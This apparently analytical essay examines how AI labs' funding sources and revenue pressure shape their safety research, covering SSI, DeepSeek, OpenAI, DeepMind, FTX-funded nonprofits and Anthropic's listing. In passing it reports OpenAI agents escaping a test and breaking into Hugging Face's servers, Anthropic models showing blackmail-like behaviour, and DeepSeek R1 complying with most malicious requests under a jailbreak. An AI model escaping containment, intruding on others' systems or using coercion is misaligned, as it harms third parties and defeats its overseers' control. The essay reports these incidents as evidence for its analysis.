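If this is right, research on generalisation would make models both more capable and easier to align. The share of SSI's spending that counts as safety might then be close to 100% or close to zero, depending on whether this research is classed as safety or capabilities. It would also be unclear whether SSI was keeping safety "ahead" of capabilities, since the same discovery would advance both. The risk is that better generalisation might make a system much more capable before anyone has checked that it has also learned the right values. Testing for that would be a separate cost, and the amount SSI spends on it would be the most informative figure in its budget.

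When Patel asked what SSI would do differently to make superintelligence go well, Sutskever mostly pointed to its technical approach and didn't mention a larger safety budget or stricter tests. He also predicted that all the leading companies would become much more cautious once AI started to feel powerful, and that their alignment strategies would become similar. He seems to think that finding the right technical approach and seeing powerful AI will do more for safety than how a lab is funded.

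### DeepSeek's years without investors

Until 2026 DeepSeek was probably as free from revenue pressure as any leading lab. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs a hedge fund called High-Flyer. According to Fortune (2026), the fund was rich enough to pay for years of AI research, and Liang controlled nearly all of DeepSeek and refused outside money for years. TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) summarises the lab's principles in that period as "no fundraising, no IPO, and no commercialization". DeepSeek charged for access to its models but didn't depend on the income.

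DeepSeek published almost nothing on safety in those years. The Future of Life Institute counted no safety papers from the lab, and it published no safety framework. Secrecy can't explain this, because DeepSeek is otherwise one of the most open labs. It has released detailed papers on how it trains its models, and it lets anyone download the models.

DeepSeek reported results from several safety tests of its R1 model in the supplementary material to its paper in the journal Nature, published in September 2025. Its researchers rated the model's own safety as moderate, roughly level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably better with an external filter. But people who download the model can run it without the filter, so tests of the bare model are more relevant to what they could do with it.

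Outside testers got worse results. In the same month, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around a model's restrictions, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. A US agency testing a Chinese competitor isn't a neutral judge, and both sets of results concern models from 2025, but the difference is too large to be explained by small choices about method.

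This fits the idea that an insulated lab follows the interests of whoever controls it. Liang wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* that he repeated this aim to investors several times. Not depending on customers seems to have helped DeepSeek do ambitious research on making models cheaper and more capable, but DeepSeek has produced little visible research on making them safe. Because China relies on government guidance, though, the published record probably understates DeepSeek's safety work.

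### Why DeepSeek raised money

DeepSeek's insulation from revenue pressure ended quickly, and competition seems to be the main reason. The Information (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, alarmed DeepSeek and prompted it to raise money. Even a lab without customers or shareholders to answer to can decide it needs billions of dollars because a rival has moved ahead.

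In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that a Chinese luggage maker with an indirect stake confirmed the amount in a regulatory filing. The terms protected DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, from most of the new investors. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, they put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, got no votes and can't sell for five years. Only a state-backed fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. Liang himself reportedly provided about 20 billion yuan of the total.

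DeepSeek paused a second funding round in July, days after comments attributed to Liang about competition between the United States and China spread online, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that by October the company had raised another $15 billion after increasing its target twice. The investors include the internet company Tencent and two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, according to registration records cited in *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (Yicai Global, 2026).

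DeepSeek has also become more commercial. Its annualized revenue reached $1 billion, more than double the figure a few months earlier, partly because it raised prices, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Fortune expects it to list its shares in Shanghai as early as the second quarter of 2027. It went from refusing all outside money to raising more than $22 billion in about six months.

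These changes came too late to explain DeepSeek's weak safety record. Its failing grade in the July 2026 index is based on evidence from before the first funding round closed, when Liang was still paying for everything.

DeepSeek's shareholders may now want it to spend less on research that doesn't raise sales. But business customers may want models that resist misuse, and a listing in Shanghai would bring more scrutiny from regulators. DeepSeek did so little visible safety research while it was insulated that it has little to cut, so commercial pressure might even improve its record.

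### Thinking Machines and other research start-ups

Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati started in early 2025, raised $2 billion within months. Unlike SSI, it went on to offer a product. Tinker, which launched in October 2025, lets customers adapt existing models to their own purposes.

At its launch the company promised to prevent misuse of its models, to share with other companies its methods for building safe systems, and to help outside alignment researchers by publishing code and data. The launch statement isn't a safety framework, because it doesn't specify which dangerous capabilities the company will test for or what it will do if it finds them.

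Tinker, Thinking Machines' service for retraining models, is an example of a product creating safety work that a lab like SSI doesn't have. Customers who can retrain a model can also train away its restrictions, so Thinking Machines had to decide whom to let in, and at first it checked applicants individually. The checks are a safety expense, but the danger they address wouldn't exist without the service, so they aren't evidence that Thinking Machines cares more about safety than SSI does.

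NVIDIA also made a "significant" investment in Thinking Machines, which sells a product, and agreed to supply it with at least one gigawatt of NVIDIA's newest systems, measured by the electricity they use. That is more than three times the 0.29 gigawatts that FutureSearch expects SSI to have in 2028. Comparing a supply agreement with a forecast is rough, but it suggests that a lab can sell products and still get money and chips for research.

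Other well-funded start-ups have also made general promises about safety. Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build powerful models that anyone can download. Nvidia was again among the investors. In its announcement, the company acknowledged that open release brings extra responsibility and promised to test models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. Testing before release matters more for Reflection than for most labs, because a company can't take back a model once people have copied it.

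AMI Labs, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion in early 2026 and warned that it would take years to turn its research into products. It describes its planned systems as controllable and safe. LeCun has long argued that designers can build limits on behaviour into a system's objectives. Safety would then be part of the design from the start, so, as at SSI, it would be hard to say how much of the budget is for safety. LeCun is much less worried about AI catastrophes than Sutskever, so the two labs may have quite different ideas of what needs testing, despite similar funding and similar language about safe design.

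### Mission or funding?

If freedom from revenue pressure were enough to produce safety research, labs that need little revenue should publish similar amounts of it. Anthropic, another such lab in its early years, had no product on the market until 2023 and relied on investors' money for about two years before that.

| Lab | Source of money | Main aim | Public safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Investors, no revenue | Safe superintelligence | None |
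| DeepSeek until 2026 | Founder's wealth, little need of revenue | AGI | Some test results, no papers in the institute's count |
| Thinking Machines | Investors, with sales from its first year | AI that customers can adapt | General promises at launch |
| Anthropic, 2021 and 2022 | Investors, no product | Safe and reliable AI | Regular papers on alignment and interpretability |

Anthropic and DeepSeek were similarly free of pressure from customers but had very different safety records, and the obvious difference between them is what their founders wanted to do. In this comparison, mission predicts safety work better than funding does. This fits the earlier finding that the three labs whose founders were most concerned with large-scale risks published nearly all the safety papers, despite large differences in funding.

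SSI fits this pattern less well. Its mission is at least as explicit as Anthropic's was, but it has published nothing. One explanation is that a mission statement is a poor measure of a founder's priorities, since any company can write one. The founders' earlier work is probably a better guide. Some of Anthropic's founders had published safety research at OpenAI, but so had Sutskever, who helped lead OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence and co-wrote a 2023 paper on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. That paper was largely about generalisation, which he now says is central to alignment. His record makes it likely that SSI does some safety research, but doesn't show how much.

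Four labs are too few for a statistical conclusion, and SSI's result is better treated as missing than as zero. We know what DeepSeek chose to publish and what it left out. SSI publishes nothing on any subject, so it could be neglecting safety or spending half its budget on it.

### Do secrecy and early stage explain the silence?

SSI's defenders could argue that it is a young company whose main asset is its ideas, so publishing its research would help richer competitors. They could also point out that it has no released model to test and no users to protect.

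The defence is reasonable for technical papers. If Sutskever is right that better generalisation would improve both alignment and capabilities, a paper on SSI's alignment methods might reveal how to build its AI. He told Patel that he had opinions about the machine-learning principle involved but that circumstances made it hard to discuss. Anthropic could publish its early interpretability work with less risk, because rivals can't immediately train a better model just by understanding what happens inside one.

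SSI's lack of published safety papers is only weak evidence that its safety share is low, so it gives someone who already trusted Sutskever little reason to stop. Suppose that, before checking its publications, we think a high and a low share are equally likely. Suppose also that a lab like SSI has a 60% chance of publishing no safety papers if its share is high and an 80% chance if it is low. Finding no papers then lowers the probability of a high share from 50% to 43%.

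Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for not having a safety policy. SSI could publish the dangerous capabilities it tests for, the conditions under which it would stop training, and the number of people who work on safety without revealing a technical idea. It could also explain how it protects its models from theft. A lab that intends to build the most powerful AI has as much reason to disclose this information as a company that sells chatbots, because a dangerous system can cause harm inside the lab or after someone steals it.

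SSI's youth explained its lack of a published safety framework better in 2024 than it does now. The company is more than two years old, and Anthropic was publishing safety research within its first year. SSI has also decided that its ideas are ready for ten times as much computing power. If it trains much larger models and still hasn't published a framework soon after, that explanation will be much harder to believe.

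SSI has also let an outsider see its work without making it public. Nvidia invested after getting what it described in its announcement as "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. SSI could give a government testing institute or an independent evaluator similar access on confidential terms, and let them report whether safety work is keeping ahead of capabilities, as SSI promised in its founding statement. SSI would give up little secrecy, and the report would be better evidence than a published budget because the evaluator could see what the money had paid for.

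## What happened to safety work when a lab's funding changed

Following one organisation through a change in funding avoids much of the difficulty of comparing labs with different founders, such as SSI and DeepSeek. OpenAI was funded first by donors, then by investors, and now by customers as well. DeepMind has had the same wealthy owner since 2014 but lost its lead over other labs during that time. In November 2022, several small alignment non-profits lost one of their main funders within days, for reasons unrelated to their research.

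### OpenAI on donations

OpenAI started with much less insulation from revenue pressure than its launch announcement implied. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk thought they should announce $1 billion, and they did. Musk eventually gave the non-profit under $45 million, and its other donors together gave over $90 million. The total of about $135 million was less than a seventh of the sum announced.

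The founders had also misjudged what the research would cost. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk, in an email that OpenAI later published, that talented people and their ideas mattered more than huge computing clusters. By September 2017 the founders were discussing how to stop being purely a non-profit. According to call notes that OpenAI released during its legal fight with Musk, he was looking for a corporate form that would remain "essentially" philanthropic. Fortune (2024) quotes an email from Musk: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

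Musk suspended his quarterly donations to OpenAI in 2017, and Altman testified that this left it with "an extremely short runway of cash" (The Verge, *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*). Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, so he had a reason to blame Musk, but OpenAI was short of money whoever was at fault. Musk left the board in early 2018, and that year OpenAI tried to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million.

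Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could have shown whether donors can hold a lab to its mission. He argued that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, and one central question, according to Fortune (2026), was whether the founders' messages to him had created a formal charitable trust. The jury did not reach that question because it found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

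OpenAI did important safety research on its small budget. In 2017 its researchers worked with DeepMind researchers, including Leike, on an early method for training AI with human feedback. But a lack of money limited how much they could do. OpenAI spent about $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, according to its tax filing. A fifth of that for safety would have been about $1.6 million.

OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In June 2020 OpenAI released its first commercial product, which let other companies build on its language models. Dario Amodei left at the end of that year and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues. This order of events fits the view that investors' money drives out people who care about safety, but distrust of OpenAI's leaders would explain the departures about as well. Anthropic's founders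 later raised investors' money themselves, so they can't have objected to it in principle.

### The 20% pledge

OpenAI made its biggest safety promise after it became a commercial success. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in January 2023. That July, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to Leike and Sutskever's superalignment team. OpenAI couldn't have offered anything close to that amount when it was funded by donors. But the team didn't receive what was pledged, so OpenAI's history is not a good argument that revenue pays for safety.

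Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI never gave its safety team the promised 20%. Six people familiar with the team's work said it received far less, through the ordinary budget that OpenAI revised each quarter. The team could also ask for extra chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused. The sources were anonymous, mostly because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

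The pledge was also vague. It was for "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", and one source said the team never learned how to calculate this amount. The table shows three readings that the source mentioned, assuming OpenAI had secured 100 chips by July 2023. The third reading also uses other made-up numbers. A chip-year is one chip used for a year.

| Reading | Chips for the team in years 1 to 4 | Total chip-years | Chip-years due in the first ten months |
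|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 16.7 |
| 5% every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 4.2 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1, 1, 2, 16 | 20 | 0.8 |

OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. On the last reading, the promise required OpenAI to provide almost no computing power by then, so OpenAI didn't necessarily break it even though the team never had close to 20%. The refused requests are better evidence, because a company that meant to deliver most of the computing power later would still have had little reason to keep rejecting small requests, unless it was very short of chips.

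OpenAI was probably short of chips, but that doesn't by itself explain why the safety team lost out. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing. He never returned to work at OpenAI, and he started SSI a month after his departure became official. Without him, the sources said, nobody on the team had enough influence to win arguments over computing power. On this account, a personal conflict hurt the team. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the beginning, which would suggest instead that products were competing with the team for chips.

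The timing doesn't help separate these explanations. On 14 November 2023 OpenAI stopped accepting new ChatGPT subscribers because it couldn't keep up with demand. The board fired Altman three days later. The surge in demand and the loss of Sutskever, the team's most powerful member, therefore came in the same week. From the accounts, I think customer demand made chips scarce, and Sutskever's absence weakened the team's claim on those that were left.

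Leike blamed the company's priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about core priorities "for quite some time". That suggests the disagreement was about more than the board's attempt to remove Altman, although Leike was describing a dispute he had lost.

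Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work, and described an approach based on rigorous testing and close feedback. Kahn read this as a shift from theoretical work on controlling future systems to tests of models already in development. Such a shift would change the kind of safety research, but not necessarily the total. Manso's theory would also predict this shift at a less patient company, since tests of current models give results within months.

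### Closures and departures

OpenAI moved the roughly 25 members of the superalignment team to other groups, but many of its safety researchers left. Fortune (2024) named eight who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that about half of the staff working on the long-term risks of very capable AI had left. Schulman went to Anthropic. Lilian Weng, who led work on the safety of OpenAI's products, left in November and later joined Thinking Machines, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Because some of these researchers moved to other labs, the field lost fewer of them than OpenAI did.

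OpenAI later closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, and its Mission Alignment team, according to The Next Web. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI had described staff changes as "streamlining" before its planned stock-market listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and Altman had asked staff to drop "side quests". OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and a spokesperson said in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that research leaders for each type of risk report to the head of safety.

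| Team | Closed | Latest big change in funding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Microsoft's investment, January 2023 | 16 months |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | $6.6 billion round, October 2024 | 3 weeks |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Recapitalisation, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Preparedness (disputed) | August 2026 | Round at a value of $852 billion, March 2026 | About 5 months |

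Three of the four closures came within six months of a big change in funding, but OpenAI changes its funding so often that this would be likely even if the two were unrelated. It had five such changes between January 2023 and March 2026, counting a $40 billion round in March 2025. The six-month periods after them cover about two thirds of the time up to August 2026. If OpenAI had closed four teams on random dates, two or three of the closures would have fallen in those periods.

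The closures are also a poor measure of safety investment. The Mission Alignment team had only seven people and promoted OpenAI's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. All seven moved to other teams. The Future of Life Institute counted two safety papers from OpenAI in 2023 and 12 in 2024, the year OpenAI closed two safety teams, though some of those papers probably report work from before the closures. The second-hand estimate of around 200 safety staff in 2026 is eight times the size of the superalignment team. That estimate covers more kinds of work, but total safety spending has very likely risen since 2023. Safety's share of spending could still have fallen, because the rest of OpenAI grew too.

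It is also debatable whether closing a separate team does harm. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes defended the decision to fold the superalignment staff into the wider research division, but agreed that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model can influence it earlier, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory favours a separate team. The best evidence would be a record of what the transferred staff worked on a year later, which OpenAI hasn't published.

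In a 2026 memo obtained by WIRED, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. He said this had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, and Chen was explaining why he was putting research and safety under one manager, so he wasn't admitting to neglect. Still, if a safety team's budget grows by half while the number of models doubles, the team has less money for each model. OpenAI may have shortened its release cycles because of competition or because it needed revenue, and in 2026 these motives are hard to tell apart.

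### The Foundation's money

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and owns about a quarter of it. OpenAI's lawyers valued that stake at roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The stake made the non-profit, which had once struggled to raise $100 million, one of the richest charities in the world, at least on paper.

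Safety has received a small part of the OpenAI Foundation's money so far. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the Foundation promised to give away $1 billion within a year. According to Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the Foundation will divide the money between curing diseases, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", meaning society's ability to cope with AI's risks. The newsletter Sources reports $100 million for research on Alzheimer's disease and $250 million for research on the economy.

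The resilience programme was finalising grants of more than $130 million when its head, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, described its plans. It covers biological threats, cyberattacks, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of the models themselves. An even split would give model safety about $33 million, or 3% of the $1 billion, though the real split could be quite different. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that the Foundation now considers this "only one part of the puzzle". This could be a retreat from alignment or a sensible response to risks such as engineered diseases.

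Grants to outsiders also can't fully replace research inside the lab. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to an independent alignment fund, it pointed out that some alignment research needs access to the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, which independent researchers rarely have. Even if the Foundation gave generously, that work would still depend on the company's budget.

The Foundation's wealth rises and falls with the value of OpenAI. If it gave away 1% of a $200 billion stake each year, it would give $2 billion, but that would fall to $1 billion if OpenAI's value halved. Its giving would then shrink just as the company was under the most pressure to cut its own costs. OpenAI's shift to commerce has probably increased the total money available for safety, but the Foundation's giving and the company's own safety spending now depend on the same business.

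### Losses and three dismissals

OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, because of demand for its newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. At that rate, OpenAI loses almost as much in a day as the non-profit raised from all its donors. Its loss for each dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 the quarter before to $1.09.

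The need for revenue has already led OpenAI to put advertising in ChatGPT, which Altman had resisted. He once called it a last resort, but OpenAI introduced it in February 2026, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). The board may add to the pressure. Olson (2026) argues in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that the directors who replaced those who fired Altman are pushing harder for investors' returns, even though they sit on a non-profit's board.

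OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute goes back to July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

By 1 October OpenAI had confirmed that three safety researchers were gone. A spokesperson told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information outside company procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers responded with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was fired over how he communicated with METR, although talking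 to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a rule while trying to do their jobs well. OpenAI hasn't said what information they shared, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule was reasonable or whether the company would have fired a product engineer for the same thing. A company preparing to sell shares has more reason than usual to control what outsiders learn about its accidents, but a secretive lab with no revenue might have been just as strict.

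The three people dismissed were a tiny part of OpenAI's safety staff, so their dismissal is weak evidence about its budget. The greater harm could be to cooperation with outsiders. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement, and a colleague who saw what happened to them might tell METR less next time. If staff became afraid to report what they found, OpenAI could spend more on safety and still get less benefit from it.

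### DeepMind's rich owner

The most useful test of how racing affects safety work would be a lab with plenty of cash that loses its lead, and DeepMind comes close. Google bought it in 2014 and covered its losses for years. Those losses were £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019, according to DeepMind's accounts, and in 2019 a Google company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind has reported profits since 2020, but its revenue came from other Alphabet companies at prices agreed within the group, so it didn't need to win outside customers.

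DeepMind published well-known safety research in these loss-making years, including a 2017 set of simple test environments for unsafe behaviour. This is the best example of a rich parent company supporting safety work with no obvious commercial return. However, at least part of the explanation is who founded DeepMind. Shane Legg, a co-founder, had worried about the dangers of advanced AI before he helped start the company, and an equally rich parent might have funded no safety work at a lab with different founders.

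DeepMind's founders didn't think Google's money was enough protection. They spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would have given the lab more independence, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind kept its funding, but Google remained free to reorganise the lab, which had no legal way to refuse a change of direction. No visible cut in safety work followed, so the failed bid is only weak evidence that losing independence harms safety.

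In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and gave the new Google DeepMind the job of building the Gemini models. Alphabet had made about $60 billion in profit the year before, so rivalry explains the merger much better than financial pressure does.

The number of people working on long-term safety went up. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by August 2024. Together, these increases made the team 1.9 times its original size. The merger also brought in Google Brain's large staff, so the team's share of the lab may not have changed much.

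Published safety research fell, however, from 13 papers in 2023 to nine in 2025, by the Future of Life Institute's count. Secrecy may explain the fall, since the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months and had made approval harder to get. The long-term safety team may also have spent more time on Gemini, since in 2024 it was in the same division as the staff who trained Gemini to behave safely.

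Competition seems to have affected the timing of safety disclosures too. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, and called the release experimental. It published the first document on the model's safety about three weeks later. Having a profitable owner evidently didn't free DeepMind from pressure to release quickly. The visible changes after DeepMind fell behind were in openness and timing. Its safety team kept growing, although economic models of racing imply that safety spending would fall.

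### When FTX collapsed

Independent alignment groups have no products and mostly aren't racing to build powerful AI, so the effect of money is easier to see in their history. One of their largest new funders in 2022 was the FTX Future Fund, a charity that Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. It launched in February and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments in AI safety and several other fields.

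On 10 November the Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some researchers lost their salaries because of fraud at the exchange rather than anything they had done, so the collapse comes close to a natural experiment.

Grantees could lose even money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's administrators can sometimes recover recent gifts for its creditors. FTX's administrators looked into $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had received in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a small group doing theoretical research, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers.

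An alignment group that loses its main donor can run out of money within months. Suppose a group spends $2 million a year, gets $1.2 million of it from one donor and has $600,000 in the bank. If the donor disappears, the group's savings cover the shortfall for six months, or for one month if it also has to return $500,000. A commercial lab that loses its largest customer has a similar problem, but it can cut prices or look for other customers, while an alignment group may have only two or three possible funders.

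FTX also bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic in 2022. Anthropic kept the cash when FTX collapsed, and FTX's administrators later sold the shares for more than $1.3 billion. If the money has already arrived, a lab that sells shares can survive its investor's collapse much more easily than a charity can survive its donor's.

Other funders replaced part of what the alignment groups had lost. Open Philanthropy, which gives away money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, invited applications from groups that FTX's collapse had hurt. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded largely by the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, offered faster grants. But Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments to long-term causes for a while and then became more selective. Meta's shares, an important source of Moskovitz's wealth, lost almost two thirds of their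 value in 2022, so the biggest remaining donor was poorer at a time when the groups needed more of his money.

Some projects shrank or disappeared. The Future Fund had offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its mind about the risks of AI. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 with $225,000 in total prizes. Funders that become more selective usually turn away newer and less certain projects first, but according to Manso's theory, those are the projects patient funders should support. Nobody seems to have counted the researchers who gave up or took jobs at commercial labs.

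The field as a whole still grew. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 400 people worked on AI safety full-time in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. But ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy and brought the field far more attention, so this growth doesn't rule out harm from the collapse. The field might have grown faster with the Future Fund's money.

Many of these groups then came to depend on another funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It supports Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in to help investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI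 go public. Much of the money for checking on AI labs would then come from people who own shares in those labs, so a crash in AI shares could cut both the labs' safety budgets and their critics' funding.

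## What Anthropic's and SpaceX's stock-market listings show

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, five months after SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that owns xAI, went public. Both labs now have public shareholders. In Bernstein's study, gaining such shareholders made companies' research less original. But both labs arranged their shares so that these investors would have little power.

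Investors still bought 980 million Anthropic shares at $83 each, up from the 825 million at $70 to $78 that the company had planned to sell, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading any moment*. The sale raised $81.3 billion, about $79 billion of it for the company and the rest for existing holders who sold shares. SpaceX had raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, compared with Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion.

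In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation. A price above the planned range doesn't suggest a large discount, although nobody can know what investors would have paid for a conventional company with the same products.

### Reading a prospectus as evidence

Before selling shares to the public, a company must publish a prospectus describing its business, its accounts and the risks to investors. If it leaves out a risk it knew about and the share price falls, shareholders can sue, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of.

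Anthropic's list of risk factors was unusually long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words, about a third of the document, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Some of the difference probably reflects changing legal habits, since the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its own models had shown behaviour resembling blackmail.

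These warnings are weak evidence of how much Anthropic will spend to prevent such outcomes, because they require little of the company and protect it in court. They are also addressed to investors, and Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. The voting rules and the accounts are better evidence, because the rules bind the company and investors can sue over false figures.

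### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single Class T share. This share pays no dividends and the trustees can't sell it, but it lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees are paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to the reporter Cory Weinberg, and get no shares.

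Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management, so their influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice. They can't order the company to hire more safety researchers or hold back a model.

At the time of the filing, the trust had four members and an empty seat. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the members as Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read the whole prospectus, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (*Anthropic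 Files Its S-1*). Trustees with these backgrounds may have to rely on Anthropic's own staff to tell them whether its safety research is adequate.

The seven co-founders control most votes on general shareholder matters through a company they own together, which holds the single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of those votes, including in the election of every director the trust doesn't choose, and issuing more stock doesn't dilute it. People who buy ordinary Class A shares split the remaining 49.9%, and Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

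The founders can use this power only if most of them agree. Otherwise, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. Seven founders choosing between two options will normally produce a majority, but they could tie if one abstained or if there were only six. Public investors might then have real influence over a decision that divided the founders, possibly one about safety.

*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how the board's seven seats are filled. The trust elects three directors. Shareholders elect another three, which in practice means the founders choose them. The trust also nominates the seventh, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

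Suppose a new model proves hard to control. The trust's three directors want to delay it and the founders' three want to release it, so the seventh director decides. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trustees need the committee's consent to replace that director. The trust therefore firmly controls three of the seven votes, one short of a majority. If the founders instead wanted the delay and public shareholders objected, the shareholders could only sell their shares.

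### How the founders and staff can overrule the trust

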